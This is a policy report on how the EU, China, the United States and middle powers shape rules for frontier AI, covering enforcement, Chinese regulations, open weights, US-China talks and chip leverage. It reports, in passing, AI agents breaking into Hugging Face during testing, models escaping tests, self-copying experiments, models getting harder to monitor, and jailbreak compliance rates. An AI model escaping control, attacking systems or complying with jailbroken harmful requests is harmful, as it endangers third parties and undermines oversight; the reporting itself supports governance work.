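The GDPR spread partly because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and a second, weaker system for other countries would have been an extra expense. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that AI compliance is different because the trained model can be identical in every market while only the documents around it change. A company can give European customers the full set of risk assessments and everyone else the minimum at little extra cost, since building the model is the expensive part.

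Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues also summarise, replies that this misdescribes the Code. Its safety measures apply to the model throughout, not to the products built with it. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

The training-data summary is a good case for Christoph. After training a model, a developer publishes a description of the websites, books and other material it used. Publishing the summary doesn't change the model's weights, so even if the EU required twice as much detail, the model would work the same for a user in Brazil. The developer can also omit the summary for a different model that it sells only outside the EU.

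But the summary is public, so the developer can't restrict it to European readers. An American novelist could use it to find out whether a developer had copied her books, and perhaps to sue. The risk of such lawsuits might eventually change which books developers train on, but it also gives developers a reason to write summaries that reveal very little. Documents that go only to the AI Office don't have this side effect, and Christoph's argument fits them better.

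Some safeguards are built into the model itself. For example, a developer may train its model to refuse detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, to reduce the risk from biological weapons. This training changes the model's weights, so the safeguard applies wherever the developer sells that model. To offer a version without it in Brazil, the developer would have to train, test and run a second model. Iradukunda is right about this case if the developer would not have added the safeguard without the EU rules.

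The developer could also meet the same duty with a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous questions and answers. The model itself stays the same, and an engineer could switch the filter off for customers outside Europe. A duty to reduce a risk therefore does not always require changing the weights, and Iradukunda's "throughout" is probably too strong. A developer may see little point in switching off a biological-weapons filter anywhere, but keeping it on would be the developer's choice rather than a technical necessity.

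Security against theft supports Iradukunda's argument even better than refusals do. The Code asks for adequate cybersecurity over a model's whole life, including strong controls on who can log in, according to the security managers' association ASIS International. Every copy of the weights is the same, so a thief who can't get them from a data centre in Frankfurt could take them from a poorly guarded one in Texas. A developer that takes the duty seriously therefore has to protect all its copies, including those outside Europe.

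Even a safeguard trained into a model's weights will not always spread beyond Europe, because a developer can build a second version without it if that costs less than keeping it. For example, a refusal that also blocks some harmless questions might lose a developer 0.1% of its sales outside Europe. If those sales are $20 billion a year, the loss is $20 million. If a second version would cost $30 million a year to train, test and run, the developer would keep the refusal everywhere. If the refusal instead lost it 0.5% of those sales, or $100 million, the developer would save money by building the second version.

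Growth also makes splitting more attractive. Once sales outside Europe reach $60 billion, even the milder refusal costs $60 million a year, twice the cost of splitting. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would also worry about bad press for selling the less safe model to Africans and Americans. But the example suggests that EU rules spread most easily when they cost developers little, and that a large company may find it worthwhile to split a model when a smaller one would not.

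A developer can also release a model later in Europe than elsewhere. It could launch a new model in the United States, finish the European assessments over the next two months, and then sell the identical model in Europe. Americans would not benefit from the EU's rules during those two months, but they would benefit later if the assessments uncovered a flaw and the developer fixed it for everyone.

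Christoph and Iradukunda are closer than they first appear, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. He adds that the EU could shape such changes only by specifying its requirements early enough. Developers plan training runs months ahead, so if a rule becomes clear only after a run has finished, they are more likely to write a document or add a filter than to train a different model. The EU isn't doing very well at specifying its requirements early. The London law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found in a September briefing that many of the issues that matter most to providers were still unclear.

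EU paperwork can also spread to other jurisdictions, for a different reason. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing its first safety report under the Code. The team can write it for the AI Office alone or in a form that other regulators would also accept. If New York, Illinois and the EU all want to see how a developer tests for the same dangers, one thorough report may be cheaper than three short ones.

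### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce all of these rules against developers. It normally begins with a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for not answering.

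If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model. It also reserves the right to interview a company's staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

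The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover, because above that 3% of turnover is the larger sum. A large developer would lose more from being shut out of the European market than from the fine. If Europe provides a fifth of its sales, a year's ban would cost it 20% of its revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 3%. But a ban would also deprive European businesses of the model, which makes the Commission's threat of one less convincing. Anton Leicht, a sceptic of European AI regulation, doubts that the EU can politically sustain enforcement against frontier developers.

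The Commission issued its first binding requests on 24 August, in two sets. In one set, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

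The other set of questions concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv and Mondaq reported that it went to more than 30 companies, but Virkkunen later put the number at about 20, plus the ten or so that received the safety questions. The figure of 30 may therefore be the total for both sets. TVN24 reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

These copyright requests are evidence against the idea that EU rules automatically become global practice. Euractiv reports that a year after developers became required to publish summaries of their training data, many had published only a sketchy one or none at all. Writing a summary is one of the Act's least demanding requirements. If companies don't do it properly for Europe, they have no practice to extend to the rest of the world.

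In October several news outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Constantin had not independently verified that report. "Investigation" may be too strong a word for what followed. In an interview ECO published on 9 November, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. The Commission was still analysing the companies' first replies.

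The dispute over whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing could determine how far the Act applies to a developer's work outside Europe. The Commission official's view is that the Act covers such a model if the EU market is affected. That view could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and developers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

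If the courts accept that reading, developers couldn't limit the resulting duty to Europe. A developer running a test in San Francisco can't know in advance whether an escaping agent will attack a server in Ohio or one in Paris, so it would have to secure every test to avoid breaking EU law. If the courts reject that reading, the EU will have little say over testing before release, when many of the summer's failures happened.

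*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. It also asked how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could be some of the best evidence so far of what developers changed. But they would not show that the EU caused the changes, because both companies already had reasons to act after the break-ins, and California was investigating OpenAI.

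Checking the answers is also a problem. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers if the replies are inadequate. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models directly, and is discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

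European leaders are seeking a global agreement on AI as well as relying on the Brussels effect. They renewed their push for one after the American elections in November, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times article. Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, on the grounds that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably happen again. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with the new Congress, though she expects it to take time.

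## How much does China shape the rules for frontier AI?

China is home to the second group of leading frontier developers and can give them orders directly, but its checks on their chatbots have little effect on developers elsewhere. It affects other countries' rules more through the models its companies give away and other governments' fear of falling behind. The global agreement that European leaders want would also need China's consent.

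### What Chinese law asks of developers

China regulates AI through separate measures for particular kinds of service rather than one broad law like the EU's AI Act. The most important are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which introduced the filing and security assessment in August 2023.

A technical standard sets the requirements for passing the assessment. Under the February 2024 version, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, a company had to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, so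 a company couldn't pass with a chatbot that refused everything.

The 31 risks don't include an AI helping someone make a pathogen or escaping its developer's control. The 2024 standard did include a request that companies watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI in malware and biological or chemical weapons, but no test for any of these.

The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and let its own staff use it without filing anything. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a similar accident in China could involve a model that nobody had to assess.

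Two later sets of rules deal with social harm. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a person and form an emotional bond with the user. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and bring in a human when a user talked about suicide. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese developers, would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*).

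| Chinese rule | In force or published | Main concern | Does it address severe risks from frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | What public chatbots tell people | Barely |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Fakes and deception | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A wide range of AI risks, including weapons and loss of control | Yes, but it is voluntary |
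| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | State support for AI and monitoring of its risks | Only in general terms |
| Rules on human-like interaction | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, self-harm and children | No |

California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but lets a company launch a model without permission, while China requires permission for reasons other than catastrophic risk. China's regulator could start testing for catastrophic risks faster than most governments, because it already has a test before launch and could add questions about pathogens to it. Testing AI agents would take more work, since a list of questions can't show what an agent will do on a computer over several hours.

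China has almost no market leverage over American frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models to the Chinese public, so Chinese regulators can't threaten to shut them out.

### Models that nobody can recall

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Suppose the European Commission decides in March that an open Chinese model is too good at breaking into hospital networks, and orders it off the market. The developer and Hugging Face can take down their copies, but a company in Milan that downloaded the weights in February still has a working model, and so does any criminal who did the same. Neither is using the developer's servers, where someone might notice an attack and block it.

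Users can also change a model after downloading it. DeepSeek's R1 model gave the Chinese government's line on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when people ran it abroad. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on those subjects and published the new version. Chinese content rules built into a model's weights can therefore affect its answers abroad, but a competent engineer can remove them, just as they can remove a model's refusal to help with biological weapons.

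Some Chinese models had weak safeguards to begin with. In September 2025, the American testing body CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testers worked for a government that competes with China, so it would be good for independent researchers to repeat the test. But bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

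Open models therefore limit what any other government can achieve by regulating developers on its own territory. American and European companies publish weights too, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, and the Chinese government could most easily stop them from releasing the next one. Its officials have already discussed release limits with labs. But open models bring Chinese companies users abroad, and Xi's proposal of an open-source community for BRICS members suggests that he wants more open models.

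### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the gap are between four and eight months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Rodriguez's more recent figure is six and a half months. In July 2026, the UK's AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

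AISI's figure is for open models from any country, so it leaves out Chinese models with unpublished weights. It doesn't cover biology, persuasion or long research projects, where the gap could be larger or smaller. It also doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards work, or how many copies of a model a country has enough chips to run.

China looks much further behind in chips than in models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under American licences, because China was trying to build its own. Bessent helps run the policy he was praising, so his estimate needs some caution. But a country can be years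 behind in making chips and only months behind in models, because its developers can use imported, smuggled or rented chips and learn from what American companies release.

The gap in models determines how much time a safety rule gives people to prepare. If an American developer gives a model with strong hacking skills only to people who defend computer systems, those defenders have perhaps four to seven months before criminals can download something similar. That is plenty of time to repair a web browser but may be too short for a hospital or a power station, which can take years to replace old equipment.

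### The "what about China?" argument

Politicians in other countries often cite Chinese progress as a reason not to regulate. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne reports that in November, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

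The argument has three premises: that a rule would slow American developers, that Chinese developers would not slow down too, and that losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents. Whether the first is true depends heavily on the rule. Reporting incidents takes a few people some time and doesn't affect training. An outside test that delays every release by three weeks would cut a six-month lead to a little over five months, but the lead wouldn't keep shrinking, because developers can train the next model during the test.

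A rule that slowed research itself could shrink the American lead. If American progress became 10% slower while Chinese progress continued at the old rate, a six-month lead would shrink by about 1.2 months each year and disappear in five years. That calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Still, competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a required test or report.

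It's also unclear how much the argument changes anyone's decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told leaders in Shenzhen he wouldn't permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". This objection has nothing to do with China, and he might oppose regulation as firmly if China had no AI companies. If so, China has little influence on the outcome, even though it gives him an argument.

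### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in their trade consultations for the first time in New York in September 2026. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the discussion, CCTV News reported. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

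The United States and China describe the dialogue differently. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, kept to "artificial intelligence" and described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

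A more important difference between China and the United States is over the role of other countries. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. The American government rejects global governance of AI. The two governments can support bilateral talks without agreeing on what the talks should lead to.

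It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place. On 8 October, the foreign ministry wouldn't give a date and referred a reporter to "the competent department", Beijing Daily reported. Taiwan's United Daily News later said the governments had settled on 27 November. On 3 December, Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for closer coordination on AI safety, but United Daily News' account of his remarks doesn't mention a meeting the week before. This omission is only weak evidence that the round didn't happen, since he was speaking about US-China relations as a whole.

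Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, in Xinhua's account, Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is much less specific. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more than the 2024 one, but neither country's military has said what it would change.

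### Could an incident channel work?

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the dialogue also cover a common scale for grading risks and firm rules on incidents, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The commentary quoted people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September, so the details would have to wait until November.

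Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. But each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

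Neither China nor the United States is fully ready to alert the other to an AI incident. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule wasn't written for an AI agent that misbehaves in a test. In the United States, OpenAI might have to report an incident to California's emergency office, while the officials in Washington who would have to alert Beijing might not hear about it.

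The dialogue also depends on the trade relationship. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce expires in January. The AI talks continued despite the dispute, at least until the summit, but the same officials run the trade and AI talks, so a collapse in one could easily stop the other.

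Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can support, VOA reports. He argues that both countries are reluctant to accept limits because the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

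### Essential or secondary?

People disagree about how much China matters to the rules for frontier AI, and each side is right about some outcomes. Some argue that no system of rules can work without China. Others reply that China has too few chips and is too far behind for its decisions to matter much.

A rule about how American companies test, report on or secure their models can work without China's cooperation. Such a rule can do most of its good in the first few months after a dangerous capability appears, since an American developer will probably be the first to build a model that has it.

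Once a Chinese company publishes a model with a dangerous skill, American rules can't keep that skill from criminals. Tighter chip controls might delay such a model, but they can't prevent it if the skill needs less computing power every year. The claim that China is secondary also depends on its developers staying behind, and a treaty meant to last decades shouldn't rely on that.

Even without signing an international agreement, China could close much of the gap that other countries' laws leave open by banning the publication of weights for models that are very good at cyberattacks. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want such a rule, because criminals can use an open model against a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. It might still refuse if it believes open models are its best way to compete with American companies.

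### What researchers in China say, and who listens

Many researchers in China worry about the same severe risks as their foreign colleagues. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, both at Tsinghua University, signed a statement in Beijing with Geoffrey Hinton and other Western scientists. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That December, a team at Fudan University reported that two open models, one American and one Chinese, had copied themselves in at least half of its trials. The researchers gave the models tools and told them to copy themselves, so the trials did not show whether the models would try to escape on their own.

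In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that a model should never cross, in areas such as biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory tested recent models and concluded that none had crossed them. The government can draw on such work, but no developer has to follow it.

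In November 2026, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the US-China dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Abiri, an Israeli legal scholar who has taught at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen, is an example of a foreigner who can take part in the Chinese debate.

Outsiders have less access to the decision itself. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) describes ideas passing from academics, think tanks and journalists to the ministries that write the rules, within limits set by the Communist Party's leadership. Foreign ideas can enter this process when Chinese scholars find them useful. Foreign campaign groups have no obvious way in, because a 2017 law requires foreign non-profits to find an official Chinese sponsor and register with the police before opening an office.

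People outside China can still work usefully with Chinese colleagues on technical questions. For its commentary on the dialogue, Yuyuan Tantian spoke to a former OpenAI engineer, participants in unofficial US-China talks and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator. McNerney suggested that California could start cooperating with China while the federal government moved more slowly, Wallstreetcn reports. A state can't negotiate a treaty, but its officials could discuss incident reports with Chinese counterparts. A researcher with a good method for deciding which incidents are serious enough to report abroad could offer it to both governments, which still need to agree on one.

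## Can countries without frontier developers influence the frontier?

An AI middle power is a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but still matters as a market, regulator, supplier or diplomatic actor. Japan, India, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU are examples. They can set conditions for sale, test models, withhold chipmaking equipment or act together, but unlike the US and Chinese governments, they can't order a company to change how it trains a model. People who work on AI policy disagree strongly about whether these measures change what frontier developers do.

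### What twenty governments have written down

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty AI middle powers for rules on general-purpose AI. Their working paper covers four areas:

- assessing whether a model could do serious damage to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or checking what companies claim about them
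- prohibiting certain uses or abilities of AI, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers worked from the original texts and usually treated each section of a document as one provision. For each provision, a researcher recorded the exact words, who has the duty, how firm the wording is, and whether the document is a binding law, guidance, a strategy or a bill. Recording the wording separately from legal status matters because official guidance often uses "must" without creating a legal duty. An AI model proposed many of the classifications, a researcher checked those against the text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The resulting dataset has 382 provisions from 101 documents.

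Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 absences, each after completing a search and finding nothing. If they found nothing but had not completed the search, they marked the area as uncertain. Most databases of AI law leave a blank both when a country has no rule and when nobody has looked for one. South Africa, for example, has no provisions in any of the four areas, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April. An absence is still weaker evidence than a provision, since a better search might find one.

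Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, but its country-by-country table supports sixteen.) But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

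The gap is widest for evaluation, where six of 136 provisions are binding. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but a later section also counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The abstract may omit Article 30 because the duty is so weak. Companies are asked to make an effort to get "high-impact" AI certified, while the EU requires testing of the riskiest models.

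South Korea has other duties for the most advanced models, but they start at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a model must also meet separate criteria for how advanced and how dangerous it is. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

Most of the other binding rules concern what people do with AI. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Across the sample, 90 of the 127 prohibitions ban a use, such as scraping photographs of faces, while 24 ban an ability. A regulator can test for a dangerous ability before a model's release, but it can act on a banned use only after somebody has broken the rule. Many of the strictest bans would be hard to enforce, since 27 of the 39 absolute bans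 include no way of detecting a breach.

These figures describe the law as written, so they can understate or overstate how much a country's rules constrain companies in practice. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. However, the researchers did not check whether authorities enforce the binding laws or have enough staff to do so. They also excluded military AI and based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which gave the EU an advantage.

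The mapping is poor evidence that middle powers cannot constrain frontier developers, because hardly any have tried binding law. The EU has made the only serious attempt, and its enforcement powers are a few months old. But the other governments may have held back because they expected to fail.

### Leicht's case for giving up

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks they would be right to expect that. His January 2026 essay is addressed to AI safety advocates, by which he means the funders, researchers and policy organisations that focus on catastrophic risks from very advanced AI. His argument has four steps:

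1. Foreign rules can no longer constrain American developers. If a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will ask the US government for help, and the foreign government will back down.
2. Campaigning for such rules damages the credibility of safety advocates. American politicians come to see AI safety as a foreign project, while governments elsewhere see local advocates as people who would sacrifice the national interest to a global cause.
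3. Safety advocates have limited people, money and credibility, so these campaigns come at the expense of other work.
4. They should therefore help middle powers to deploy AI safely, defend themselves against its misuse and avoid economic decline.

Leicht accepts that a large market can force a developer to change how it builds its models, but he objects on political grounds. He thinks rules like the EU's privacy law spread when few politicians were paying attention and mid-level officials could work out the details. Presidents now pay attention to AI, and European governments have to fear American retaliation.

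Leicht's evidence that foreign rules are failing is mostly the AI Act's unpopularity and repeated delays. But the delays did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, and Leicht himself says the Act's problems apply least to those duties. He also doubts that the EU's Code of Practice makes companies much more transparent than California's SB 53 does. This criticism is fair on publication, where California requires more, but not on outside testing.

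Leicht's other example is a September 2025 appeal for "red lines", in which campaigners and scientists asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. He has the impression that most powerful AI decision-makers haven't heard of it. The White House has since rejected global governance of AI outright, which supports his view that the United States won't accept limits written elsewhere.

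The rest of the case against foreign rules is prediction. Leicht expects the EU to give way whenever enforcement becomes costly for a frontier developer, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would want Europeans to regulate American AI companies. Neither has had a proper test. The AI Office has sent companies questions since August, but it hasn't yet ordered one to do anything expensive. An order that delayed an important launch would be a much better test than more questions.

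The claim about credibility rests largely on Leicht's own observations of politics. He reports that American advocates often have to deny that they want to import European rules. He also says that European advocates have hesitated to support new data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race, and that this hesitation can easily look like working against their own countries. Both effects are plausible, but he doesn't name a bill that failed because of them. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws despite the association with Europe.

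His arguments for working on deployment are stronger, and they don't depend on the EU's failure. Criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare. Middle powers are also more exposed economically. If AI replaces large numbers of American workers, the US government can tax the AI companies and redistribute the money, but a country whose workers lose their income to a foreign AI company has no such company to tax. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, add that middle powers could even lead the world in adapting AI to their governments and economies.

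Schwab and colleagues point out that governments have largely taken this advice already, since most of their rules concern how people use AI. Leicht's criticism therefore applies more to campaigners than to legislators. The two kinds of work also overlap. For example, a hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks needs to know what the newest models can do, and the best information often comes from the tests and incident reports that regulation of developers would require.

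### Buyers, testers and go-betweens

A government can set conditions as a customer as well as a regulator. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, with checks before release and after a major model update. The United States would probably find it harder to object to a customer's requirements than to a fine. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have more reason to produce it for everyone. But suppliers can often satisfy such conditions with documents alone, and a government contract is worth much less than access to a whole market.

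Testing also gives middle powers some influence. The UK's AI Security Institute has found flaws that American developers then fixed, though it couldn't have forced them to. Schwab and colleagues count eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings. A government could give its own evaluators legal powers without waiting for an international agreement. Or it could send its incident records to the EU AI Office and rely on the EU's powers, although the Office would decide which cases to pursue.

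Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that middle powers with technical skill and good relations with both the United States and China, such as Singapore, South Korea and India, could help check AI models or help each side understand the other's rules. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer, so governments have to rely on tests, audits and certificates, much as drug regulators approve medicines without fully understanding how they work. The United States and China have little reason to trust each other's certificates.

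A go-between would be useful for the new US-China incident channel, which still needs an agreed way to decide which incidents are serious. A go-between would find it much harder to examine the models themselves. China is unwilling to show outsiders its developers' confidential weights, and it may not see South Korea, which hosts American troops, as neutral. A country like Singapore could probably help design a common scale for rating incidents long before either government let it inspect a frontier model.

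Middle powers also help write international agreements. The G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan started in 2023, was the first multilateral agreement to single out the most advanced AI systems, according to Schwab and colleagues. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, covers AI in general. The eight countries in Schwab and colleagues' sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duties aimed at general-purpose models.

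If governments eventually negotiate red lines, they will have few national laws to draw on. The mapping found only one prohibition on AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on AI that can carry out cyberattacks. No prohibition in the sample defines how capable a model has to be before the ban applies. A middle power could write and test such a definition now for negotiators to use. The definition would still have little effect on frontier developers until the United States or China adopted it.

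### Four countries in the chip supply

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have more direct leverage, because frontier developers need chips that depend on companies in all four.

| | What its companies supply | What could make a threat costly |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML needs American components and sells other machines to China |
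| Taiwan | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan relies on American support against China |
| Japan | Chipmaking materials, wafers and production equipment | Japan relies on its American alliance and on Chinese raw materials |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly | Its chipmakers have factories in China that need American permission to import equipment |

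*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the American think tank CSIS, adds Germany to the list of countries that control important points in this supply chain. The United States consulted its allies before restricting chip exports to China in October 2022 but acted alone, which CSIS's earlier *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls a major diplomatic gamble. China could still have bought equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies, so the United States needed those two governments to impose controls too.

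They did so in 2023, and the United States and the Netherlands kept negotiating over ASML's older machines into 2024. But War on the Rocks reports that neither ally matched all of the American controls. For example, neither banned its citizens from working in China's advanced chip factories. This suggests that both had some power to refuse, but they used it to narrow an American policy, and there is no sign that they asked for safety rules in return.

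Governments have also restricted chip supplies to pressure other countries without American direction, in disputes unrelated to AI. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies found other suppliers or began making the materials at home, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. After South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative office, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to the country in September 2025 but suspended them within days.

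No government is publicly known to have used its place in the chip supply chain to make the United States or an American developer accept a safety rule. *Challenges to Chokepoints* points out that nobody has tested empirically how much leverage these positions give middle powers, although governments are spending billions to acquire them.

Retaliation could come from either superpower. China threatened both the Netherlands and Japan over their export controls, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars, China went further and blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Netherlands suspended the order it had used to take control.

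The United States could attach conditions to exports of AI chips, restrict cloud services, impose tariffs or pressure countries that rely on it for defence, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Even Japan, a chip supplier, is exposed, because its new industrial AI project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings therefore advises supplier countries not to threaten to withhold their supplies, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on all sides.

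Such a threat would be difficult to carry out, as Taiwan's case shows. To force OpenAI to accept outside testing, Taiwan might have to stop TSMC from shipping chips to Nvidia. OpenAI could keep training on the chips already in its data centres, while TSMC would lose revenue immediately and Taiwan would risk losing American support. Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal", although he thinks a government might do it anyway if AI had already ruined its economy.

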